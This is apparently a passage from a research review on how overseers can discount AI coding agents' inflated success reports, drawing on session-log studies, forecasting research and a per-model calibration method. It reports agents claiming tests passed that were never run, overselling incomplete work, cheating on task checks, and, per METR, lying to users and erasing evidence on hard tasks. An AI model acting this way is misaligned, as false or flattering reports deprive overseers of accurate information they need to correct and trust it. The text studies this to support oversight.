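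Opus found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) but in only 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions (about four). The figure of around 2% in Transluce's summary is therefore the SWE-chat rate. The rate for the two collections together is about 1.1%.

These figures leave out a lot of ordinary overselling. In one milder case, the agent listed a new menu link as verified, although the link was behind a login that the agent could not get past. Under the rubric this is overselling, but not severe, because the user can see at a glance whether the link is there. When a transcript left the severity unclear, the judge had to answer no.

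### Failures that developers noticed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted an episode of misalignment only where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Of their 20,574 sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had published with another tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

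Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, the agent claimed that an upload, a test or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had not. The percentage is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because the model's labels for the kind of failure matched the experts' in only 84% of a sample of 100.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions, and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. If each occurred in a different session, they would cover 18% of the 20,574 sessions, and the share is lower if some sessions contained several. The 22.58% is also not the share of reports that were false, because Tang and colleagues did not count the accurate ones.

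Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes, while the number of episodes per developer message fell. Agents may therefore have misreported less often, even though the share grew. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages and the share involving misreports rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 per hundred messages.

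Some of the growth probably occurred because command-line sessions became more common over the period. Self-reporting problems made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20.36% in code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026), a separate study of SWE-chat, examined false or unsupported reports that the agents themselves later admitted to. Overstated success was the most common kind. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes. These averages leave out false reports that nobody noticed, because the log shows no response to them, and those may take more work to fix later.

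### Incomplete summaries and false ones

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the agent's final message in each session, its report, with the log of its actions. They started with 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, of which 5,115 had both a usable report and a log. A model split each report into claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

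A report can leave out most of an agent's actions and still be accurate. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Because each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions can mention at most 7% of them, however honest the agent is. If an agent writes that it fixed the login bug and that the tests pass, and both statements are true, the report is accurate even though it leaves out every file the agent opened.

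An omission misleads when the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next. Examples are a failed test and a file that the agent was asked to review but never opened. The one-in-eleven figure doesn't separate these omissions from harmless ones. It is also nearly useless as a warning sign, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

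A false summary states something that did not happen. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log shows that it only read files and searched the text of the tests, and never ran them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count such claims. When simple matching rules could not settle a claim, they had a model decide whether the log supported it. By this count, 35.3% of claims had no support.

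They then checked the model's verdicts on 99 claims by hand, and the model failed. It accepted 67% of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.185. The model mostly erred toward acceptance, accepting 37 claims that the human rejected and rejecting 7 that the human accepted.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3%. The true share of unsupported claims is probably higher, because the model favoured the agent, but a sample of 99 is too small to show by how much. The figure is also not the rate of false claims, because an unsupported claim may be true, for example if the tests ran in an earlier session.

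Another result relies on extracting agents' plans from what they wrote before acting, a step that did pass its check. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more the steps implied by its report resembled the plan rather than the log. In the sessions with the largest departures, the report was usually closer to the abandoned plan than to the log. The researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so this does not show that the reports were wrong about the outcome. But it is a reason to check the log when an agent has departed from its plan.

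### Hard tasks

Misreporting appears to be much more common on hard tasks. METR, which evaluates AI agents' capabilities and risks, studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to have completed them. METR counts lying to users and erasing evidence as deceptive.

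The word "routinely" can't be turned into a rate, because METR's collection of incidents has no matching count of hard tasks that the agents reported honestly. METR drew the incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests, and people write up an incident because something went wrong. The companies could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. The incidents give an overseer reason to be more suspicious of reports on hard tasks, but they don't show how much to discount those reports.

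### Why the rates differ so much

OverclaimBench, the test of false completion claims, produced far higher figures than the session logs:

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report about files read | Incomplete test runs | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report about files read | All test runs | 54.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreport that the developer objected to | Episodes of misalignment | 22.6% |
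| Tang and colleagues | Misreport that the developer objected to | All sessions | At most 18% |
| Zhang (Transluce) | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang (Transluce) | Severe overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% |

Some of the gap between OverclaimBench and SWE-chat comes from their denominators. OverclaimBench's rate of 80.4% is based only on incomplete runs. Counting all runs lowers it to 54.6%, which is still thirty times the SWE-chat rate of severe overselling.

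The measured rate of misleading reports also depends on the threshold for calling a report misleading. About a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench only left out a gap, and they counted whether or not anyone would have been harmed. The Transluce team found omissions harder to spot than false statements, because the judge has to search the whole transcript for something that isn't there. Many of the omissions it found would not have been severe.

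The tasks also differ, since few daily tasks demand as much reading as the OverclaimBench scenarios. The two Transluce collections show more clearly how much the setting matters, because the same judge applied the same rubric to both, yet the rate in one was more than ten times the rate in the other. The sessions differed in their users, tasks and models, and Transluce warns against comparing models on this data because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

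Detection errors can make a measured rate too high or too low. When something is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the result. If 1% of sessions contain severe overselling, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about half of its flags are wrong and the measured rate is about double the true one. Transluce tuned its judge mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which usually means missing more real ones. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, the model that failed the hand check caught only 26 of the 63 claims that the human rejected. The fixed rule that Smyth and colleagues used to count files avoids part of this problem.

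Finally, some failures leave no trace in a log. Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer noticed it and complained in the chat. They missed cases where the developer trusted the agent and moved on, so their method works worst where people rely most on reports. A judge that reads transcripts finds some of these cases, but it can't find a bug that neither the agent nor its tests revealed. The faulty patches that reviewers rated highly in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues might look like honest successes in a session log.

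### Using a correction from tests in daily work

For an agent that just reports "finished", the discount factor is the share of those reports that are true. It depends on the agent's base rate, b, and on m, the share of its incomplete tasks that it presents as complete. If the agent also reports every completed task as complete, then:

share of "finished" reports that are true = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × m)

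In OverclaimBench, the agent completed 32.1% of its tasks (b) and reported 80.4% of the incomplete ones as finished (m), so 37% of its "finished" reports were true. An overseer might give the same agent routine work, of which it completes 90%. If it misreports incomplete tasks as often as before, 92% of its "finished" reports will be true, although the agent is no more honest. Applying the test's factor of 0.37 would lead her to count 100 "finished" reports as 37 completed tasks, when about 92 were complete.

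Taking a correction factor from the session logs would be just as wrong, because they give neither b nor m. The 1.8% rate covers only severe overselling, leaving out milder overselling and honest mistakes, and it is a share of sessions, not of reports. It therefore doesn't show that 98% of "finished" reports are true.

A correct average from her own work could still mislead her about the tasks that matter most. Suppose 90 of her 100 tasks are routine and the agent completes 95% of them, while the other 10 are hard and it completes 30%. If m is 80% for both, 91% of all its "finished" reports are true, but only 35% of those on hard tasks are. If METR is right that agents mislead more when the work is hard, m is higher on the hard tasks and even fewer of those reports are true.

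Hard tasks also make the factor harder to learn, because an agent may pass the check by cheating. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. An overseer whose check missed the cheating would record those runs as successes and learn a factor that gave the agent's reports too much credit. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

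An overseer can still use a benchmark for a first guess at m, then estimate b from her own tasks, separately for routine and hard work. She should choose which outcomes to check before she knows whether anyone has complained. If she relies only on complaints, she will record every false report that nobody caught as a success.

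## What research on human forecasters shows about correcting bias

Psychologists have long compared people's stated probabilities with outcomes, and they have tried two remedies for overconfidence. One is to train forecasters to give better probabilities. The other is to adjust the probabilities afterwards, as an overseer does with a discount factor.

### Training the forecaster

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research up to 1980 and concluded that weather forecasters with several years' experience of giving probabilities were quite well calibrated. Most other people were overconfident, and more so on harder tasks (summary reprinted in the Daily Speculations blog post *Calibration of Probabilities*, 2023). Matsnev's tests of AI agents showed the same pattern.

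Experts can be as overconfident as anyone. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) studied physicians who estimated the chance that a patient had pneumonia. Their estimates went as high as 88% in cases where the true figure was about 14%. The usual explanation for why weather forecasters do better is that they make many forecasts and soon learn how each one turned out, while physicians often don't.

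In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants feedback over eleven sessions of 200 judgements each. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A three-session course had much the same effect. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

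The best evidence on training comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

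The table gives average Brier scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so for a question with two outcomes, their scores are twice what the version used for agents A and B would give.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
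| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among forecasters who worked alone, training lowered the mid-question score by 10% in the first year and about 8% in the second. The second-year figure may understate the effect, because some of the "untrained" group had received a different kind of training the year before. Teamwork helped more than training, and the passage of time helped more than either, because forecasters knew more by the last week.

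Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, the superforecasters, together in small teams. Their lead over other forecasters doesn't measure the effect of training, because they were selected for their earlier performance and made more forecasts per question, an average of 7.8 against 1.6 in the ordinary teams.

Training improved calibration, though the effect was only just significant in each year, and it improved resolution more clearly. The gain in resolution is an advantage over correcting the numbers afterwards, because a discount factor does not change resolution.

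All the groups remained somewhat overconfident. When people gave a forecast of 100% early in a question's life, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% near the end. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to a failure to update. Correcting those forecasts would have required a different factor for each stage, as with the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

### Combining several forecasts

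The tournament teams also transformed forecasts after collecting them, and most of that work concerned how to combine many people's forecasts into one.

Forecasts can be combined by averaging the probabilities, or by averaging their log odds and converting the result back to a probability. Averaging log odds gives a very confident forecaster more influence. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an event at 50%, 70% and 99%. The average of their probabilities is 73%. Their log odds are 0, 0.85 and 4.60, with a mean of 1.81, which converts back to 86%. If all three had said 70%, both methods would give 70%.

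The next step is to extremize, which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%:

combined log odds = d × mean log odds

With d = 2, the three forecasts of 70% have mean log-odds of 0.85, which doubles to 1.69 and converts back to 84%, a more confident forecast than any of the three.

Moving the average of several forecasts further from 50% can be right, because the forecasters may know different things. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and three forecasters each have independent evidence that moves the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, so each says 70%. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, get 343:27, and say 93%. If all three forecasters had read the same news story, the right answer would still be 70%. Adjusting by a factor of 2, which squares the odds and gives 84%, is a guess that their evidence partly overlaps.

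Users can estimate d from past outcomes. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a formula of this kind with a single parameter and tested it on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. It did better than several widely used methods of combining forecasts.

A factor that someone picks after seeing the outcomes will look better than it deserves. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this worry and borrows a factor from theory instead. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) had worked out which factor does best in the worst case, if each extra forecaster adds less new information than the last. For n forecasters it is:

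d = n × (√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) ÷ (n² − n − 1)

This gives an extremizing factor of 1.42 for three forecasters, which would turn 70% into 77%, and the factor approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows. The original result concerned estimates of quantities, and the post extended it to log odds. Extremizing helped slightly on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. Averaging probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.122 (lower is better), averaging log odds gave 0.116, and extremizing by the theoretical factor gave 0.111.

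A larger mistake is to push the forecast away from the wrong point. Take the three forecasts of 70% again, but for a kind of event that happens 90% of the time. Each forecaster must have seen evidence *against* the event, and three pieces of evidence against it should lower the estimate. The formula then becomes:

combined log odds = base-rate log odds + d × (mean log odds − base-rate log odds)

With d = 2, this gives 38%, while the simple version gives 84%. In the Metaculus data, 36% of the questions resolved positively, and extremizing away from 36% improved the score from 0.111 to 0.106. The post warns that this is partly cheating, since nobody knew the 36% in advance. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also recommends starting from the base rate. On several public data sets, its method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73%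 of cases, most often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

### Why one forecast needs shrinking and an average needs stretching

Individual forecasters are overconfident, yet the average of their forecasts is underconfident. A game in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain why. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the chance of two heads. Someone who sees neither toss should say 25%. Someone who sees only the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails.

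Now suppose a forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated toss, and believes she has seen the two that count. She states 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts average 25%, the true rate. But the two tosses that count both come up heads in only half the cases she rates at 100%, and in a sixth of those she rates at 0%. She looks overconfident, and the right correction is to change her 100% to 50% and her 0% to 17%. This lowers her Brier score (on the 0-to-1 scale) from 0.25 to 0.17.

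Averaging a crowd of such forecasters, each misled by a different unrelated toss, cancels their errors. When the first toss is heads, about half of them say 100% and half say 0%, so the average is 50%, which is correct. When it is tails, they all say 0%, which is also correct. The average has a Brier score of 0.125 without any correction, and shrinking it would only make it less accurate.

The average forecast can also be too cautious. For example, two forecasters might estimate the chance that two fair coin tosses both land heads, each having seen a different toss. Each will say 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails, so both are perfectly calibrated. If both say 50%, two heads are certain, but the average is still 50%. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident.

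Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One cause is that each forecaster allows for her own ignorance but not for what the others know. The other is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%, so random errors near those limits mostly push forecasts towards the middle. For example, if the true chance is 95%, two forecasters who err equally far in log odds, in opposite directions, might say 99% and 81%, which average to 90%. Averaging in log odds gives 95%, so it mostly removes this second distortion, but it doesn't correct for information that the forecasters don't share.

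### Recalibrating before or after combining

In the coin game, a user could shrink each misled forecaster's numbers and then average them. She would get 33% when the first toss is heads and 17% when it is tails, but the right answers are 50% and 0%. She would still have to stretch the average, even though she had corrected each forecaster.

Researchers with the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System (ACES), another IARPA-funded forecasting project, tried both orders on 176 resolved questions, with forecasts from 1,401 volunteers. They fitted each correction on 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every question.

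| Method | Improvement in Brier score over a simple average |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log odds | 26.7% |
| The same, with a separate correction for each person | 28.2% |

The order of recalibrating and averaging mattered less than the scale used. Recalibrating first and then averaging in log odds gave the best results, but the 95% interval for the 21.9% figure is wide, from about 9% to 35%.

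The correction for individual forecasts multiplied the log odds by 1.16 and then subtracted 0.70, which turns 70% into 57%. Most of the events the volunteers were asked about never happened, and the volunteers had rated them too likely, so the correction mainly moved forecasts down towards a low base rate. A discount factor moves an AI agent's overconfident reports down in the same way.

Personal corrections improved the average score only slightly, and did worse than the shared correction on 131 of the 176 questions. Many volunteers had answered too few questions to estimate their individual bias, so the statistical model pulled their corrections towards the group's. An overseer with a new AI model could likewise start from the correction for similar models.

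### How much of the error is bias?

The coin game belongs to a model that splits forecasting error into three parts. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Information is the part of the variation in someone's forecasts that goes with the outcome, and noise is the variation that doesn't. The misled forecaster had a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 was information and 0.125 was noise. Satopää and colleagues define the terms on an underlying scale of evidence:

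bias = mean of the forecaster's signal − mean of the true signal

information = covariance of the two signals

noise = variance of the forecaster's signal − that covariance

They applied the model to the Good Judgment Project and found that training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters all worked mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to remove bias. Commoncog, a business blog, quotes Satopää on early results in which only teamwork seemed to have reduced bias at all. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same team found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

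If events that an agent gives a 90% chance happen only 60% of the time, an overseer can't tell from the calibration record alone whether the cause is bias or noise, since noise also makes high forecasts come true less often than stated. Discounting the agent's high forecasts helps in both cases. But if the cause is noise, she can do better by averaging several estimates, provided their errors differ.

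The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Satopää and colleagues consider this plausible in a tournament with a proper scoring rule, where anyone who knew of an error would gain by removing it. The assumption would be implausible for an agent that inflates its claims to get work.

### Weighting experts by test questions

A user can decide how much weight to give each expert instead of changing the experts' numbers. Roger Cooke's classical model does this for questions that have no data, such as the risk from an eruption. Each expert answers the real questions and some calibration questions from the same field. The expert doesn't know the true answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst will. Experts give a range for each quantity, such as one that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

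The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy and on information. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right as often as stated would have a record at least as bad as the one observed. If two of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about 26%, and the expert passes easily. If seven fall outside, it is about 1 in 110,000. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a chosen level.

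*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke note in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Panels weighted by the experts' performance on the calibration questions beat equally weighted panels on those same questions in 32 of the 33 studies.

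That test favors the weights, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%. The weighted panel still won in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries. Its statistical accuracy was only 75% of the equally weighted panel's, but its ranges were about twice as informative, which gave it the higher combined score. A user who cares most about statistical accuracy might reasonably prefer equal weights.

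Earlier checks were less favourable. Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but later found none across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight when predicting that same question. The argument is sound, though Cooke invented the method. Performance weights still do less well on questions that weren't used to set them, and an overseer who ranks AI models on a dozen checked tasks should expect a drop on new tasks too.

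### Institutions that publish their correction

Tournament forecasters had little reason to mislead anyone, unlike people who want approval for a project. Mellers and colleagues paid the forecasters a fixed sum regardless of accuracy, and the leader boards rewarded good scores.

In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials to add a percentage, or uplift, to the cost estimates of public projects to offset what it called optimism bias. The consultancy Mott MacDonald had compared the results of 50 large projects with their original estimates. The starting uplifts for capital costs were 24% for standard buildings, 44% for standard civil engineering, 66% for non-standard civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects. Officials could reduce an uplift by showing that they had dealt with the causes of past overruns, so the people who wanted a project had some influence over how much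 their estimate was corrected.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed a more exact version called reference class forecasting. The planner collects past projects of the same kind, lists how far each overran, and chooses an uplift that would have covered the overrun in a given share of them. In guidance for the UK Department for Transport in 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI set the uplift for rail at 40% for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and at 57% for an 80% chance.

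An early use of the rail uplifts was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. The promoters had added a contingency that brought the total to about £320 million. Applying the uplifts to the base cost instead gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for a four in five chance. The city later built a different route at a much higher cost, so we can't tell from this case whether the correction was accurate.

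An uplift, like a discount factor, can make the total about right without identifying which projects will overrun. It also depends on the bias remaining stable, as it did for a long time. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) examined 258 transport projects and found that costs had exceeded estimates by 28% on average, with no improvement over 70 years.

Those figures predate the uplifts. A promoter who expects a 40% uplift can cut a £255 million estimate to £182 million, and the uplift will bring it back to £255 million. There is little evidence on whether promoters did this. Estimates also change because methods and projects change, and the final costs needed for a comparison aren't known until many years later.

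Research on stock analysts provides somewhat better evidence. Analysts at investment banks rate shares from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and their ratings tend to be too favourable, especially when their own bank has helped to sell the company's shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used the size of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to tell large investors from small ones. Large investors bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They read each rating as roughly one step worse than its wording, and discounted more heavily when the analyst's bank had helped to sell the shares. Small investors took the ratings literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and doing nothing after "hold".

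In a later paper, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that many analysts with a conflict of interest gave overly positive ratings but less optimistic earnings forecasts. This makes sense if they aim the ratings at small investors, who take them at face value, and the forecasts at large ones, who would notice an error. The finding is good evidence that reporters adapt to their audience, but it doesn't show that analysts inflated their ratings more because investors discounted them.

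Analysts' stock ratings became less inflated in the early 2000s. In 2002 US regulators made firms publish the percentage of their ratings that were buys, holds and sells. Barber and colleagues (2006) found that the percentage of buys fell steadily from mid-2000, and thought the rule was partly responsible. But stock prices were also falling and regulators were investigating the banks, so the effect of publication is hard to isolate.

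### What carries over to AI agents

Corrections for people worked best when there were many scored outcomes. Each forecaster in the tournament answered around 50 or 60 questions a year, and the events resolved on their own. An agent can produce that many reports in an afternoon, but somebody has to check the work. Checking too few reports is risky, as one tournament question shows. It asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and went lower. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question and untrained individuals 1.31, where lower is better, so someone who saw only that outcome would have concluded that training does harm.

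As in Cooke's method, an overseer could get outcomes more easily by mixing tasks with known answers into the agent's real work. The results will apply to the real work only if the added tasks are as hard as the real ones and the agent treats them the same way.

People are also fairly stable reporters. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people in the tournament, found that their skill was surprisingly consistent over two years, and that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in the second. One version of an AI model may be even steadier than a person, but its developer can replace it at any time, and the overseer can't assume that the old record applies to the new version.

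The comparison is weakest where it depends on errors being independent. Averaging worked in the coin game because a different toss misled each forecaster. If the same toss had misled them all, the average would have been as wrong as any one forecast, and extremizing would have made the shared error worse. AI models seem to share many errors. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models from different companies, which mostly made the same predictions about success, and most of those shared predictions were wrong. Copies of a single model probably share even more errors.

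Some independent information may remain. The median factor that Elahi and colleagues applied to the combined log odds of two models was 0.65, which is equivalent to extremizing their average by a factor of 1.3. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula gives 1.29 for two forecasters. The two numbers match by coincidence, but both are well below 2, the factor that would suit independent evidence. An overseer should still recalibrate each model first, because extremizing would magnify any overconfidence.

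Finally, the tournament forecasters were predicting events they couldn't influence and had no stake in. An agent reports on its own work, and its training may have rewarded it for sounding successful. In that respect it is more like a project promoter or a bank's analyst than a superforecaster, so the good results from the tournaments are a poor guide to how it would respond if it knew its reports were being discounted.

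## Experiments that learn a correction for each model

Some early schemes set their corrections by hand. In *ReConcile* (2023), several language models discuss a question and then vote. The scheme weights each vote at 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the model's stated confidence. It uses the same conversion for every model, so the overconfident agent A, at 90%, would still outweigh the calibrated agent B, at 70%. The designers knew they could learn a conversion from outcomes, but that takes many checked answers, and they wanted a method that worked with only a few.

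*MARGIN*, which Joss Armstrong of Ericsson published in October 2026, learns a separate correction for each model while the models work.

### How MARGIN updates a discount factor

MARGIN sorts each model's reports into three confidence bands: below 33%, from 33% to 67%, and above 67%. For each band it keeps two running averages, one of how often the model was right and one of the confidence it stated. Each new report counts for 4% of the average:

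new average = 0.96 × old average + 0.04 × new value

The band's discount factor is the accuracy average divided by the confidence average.

Suppose agent A's averages in the top band are 0.60 for accuracy and 0.90 for confidence, which gives a factor of 0.67. A states 90% on a new task and fails. Its accuracy average falls to 0.96 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.576, its confidence average stays at 0.90, and the factor falls to 0.64. A's next "90%" becomes 57.6%, whereas after a success it would have become 61.6%.

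Because older outcomes count for less, the averages mostly reflect the last 25 or so reports in the band. This lets the factor follow changes in A's performance but also makes it noisy. Even if A's true success rate stayed at 60%, the accuracy average would typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

Armstrong proves that the estimate is biased if trust falls faster after a failure than it rises after a success, though this may seem prudent. If a failure counts for 8% and a success for 2%, A's accuracy average settles around 27% instead of 60%. In one test, those rates raised the ECE from 2.9 to 27.4 percentage points (0.03 to 0.27 on the scale used for agents A and B).

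A band with few reports gives an unreliable factor, so MARGIN blends it with the model's overall factor, which pools all three bands. With n reports in the band:

factor used = n/(n + 100) × band factor + 100/(n + 100) × overall factor

Say A has 100 reports in the top band, with the same averages as before, and 25 in the middle band. In the middle band, it stated 50% on average and was right 45% of the time. The band factors are 0.67 and 0.90, and the overall factor is (60 + 11.25) ÷ (90 + 12.5) = 0.70. Blending brings the top band's factor to 0.68 and the middle band's to 0.74.

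Now suppose A reports 65% on one task and 68% on another. The first report is in the middle band and becomes 48%. The second is in the top band and becomes 46%, so it now ranks below the first. Without blending, they would have become 59% and 45%. Unlike a single discount factor, separate factors for separate bands can change the order of one model's reports, and therefore the model's AUROC. The change is an improvement if A is right more often when it is moderately confident. That is doubtful in this example, because the middle band's factor comes from reports that averaged 50% and is weak evidence for how to correct a report of 65%.

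For most purposes, one discount factor per model would have worked about as well as dividing the reports into bands. In four of Armstrong's six tests, varying the number of bands from one to five changed the ECE by less than 0.3 points. Using ten or twenty bands made the ECE clearly worse in two of them, probably because each band had too few reports.

### Choosing among 18 models

Armstrong gave coding problems to 18 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3.2, and asked each for a program and a confidence from 0 to 100. None of the models is near the current frontier. Armstrong used tests to determine which programs worked. MARGIN started with no history and corrected each report before receiving its outcome. It then added up the corrected confidences for each answer and picked the answer with the highest total.

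The table gives results before and after correction, with ECE in percentage points. BigCodeBench here means its hard subset, with 144 usable tasks.

| Benchmark | ECE | More confident of two models was right | Selected program worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.8 → 2.0 | 46.5% → 81.7% | 94.5% → 95.3% |
| MBPP | 17.5 → 1.9 | 49.9% → 81.3% | 87.9% → 92.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 72.7 → 13.0 | 42.4% → 63.4% | 13.9% → 27.9% |

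The middle column covers pairs of models that tried the same task when exactly one of them was right, so picking at random would score 50%. On BigCodeBench, trusting the more confident model scored below that. Models with higher average confidence tended to pass fewer tasks (correlation −0.69). MARGIN helps because it soon heavily discounts the confidence of a weak model that always sounds sure.

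The last column depends partly on how the coordinator breaks ties. With uncorrected confidence, the leading programs were tied on 78.5% of BigCodeBench tasks, and a fixed order of model names decided between them. Random tie-breaking would have raised the uncorrected result on BigCodeBench from 13.9% to 15.1%, making MARGIN's gain slightly smaller. On HumanEval, the fixed order must have favoured good models, because random tie-breaking would have lowered the uncorrected result from 94.5% to 86.2%. MARGIN would have scored 95.0% with random tie-breaking, so its gain on HumanEval would have been clear, whereas the table shows almost none.

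All of these gains are relative to a vote with uncorrected confidence, which is a weak baseline. Two programs count as the same answer only if their code is practically identical, so the vote treats working programs that differ only in a variable name as different answers. In most cases, the vote therefore probably picked the answer of the model with the highest corrected confidence. An overseer might do as well by finding the strongest model and using it alone, which would cost much less than running 18. Armstrong did not test this, and says the results don't show that a pool is better than its best member.

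### New kinds of work

A correction learned on easy tasks may be wrong for hard ones. To test this, Armstrong let nine of the models work through one set of tasks and then switched them, unchanged, to another set. Each method kept what it had learned from the first set.

The table gives the ECE on the second set, in percentage points, for MARGIN and two of the five methods it was compared with. Online Platt scaling adjusts a scale and a shift after every outcome. The recent success rate uses only the share of the model's last 200 answers that were right, not the stated confidence.

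| Change of work | Uncorrected | MARGIN | Online Platt scaling | Recent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 66.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 43.5 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 66.8 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 40.4 |
| Science questions to business questions | 18.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| School maths to competition maths | 26.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| HumanEval to the same tasks with stricter tests | 8.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
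| MBPP to the same tasks with stricter tests | 18.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

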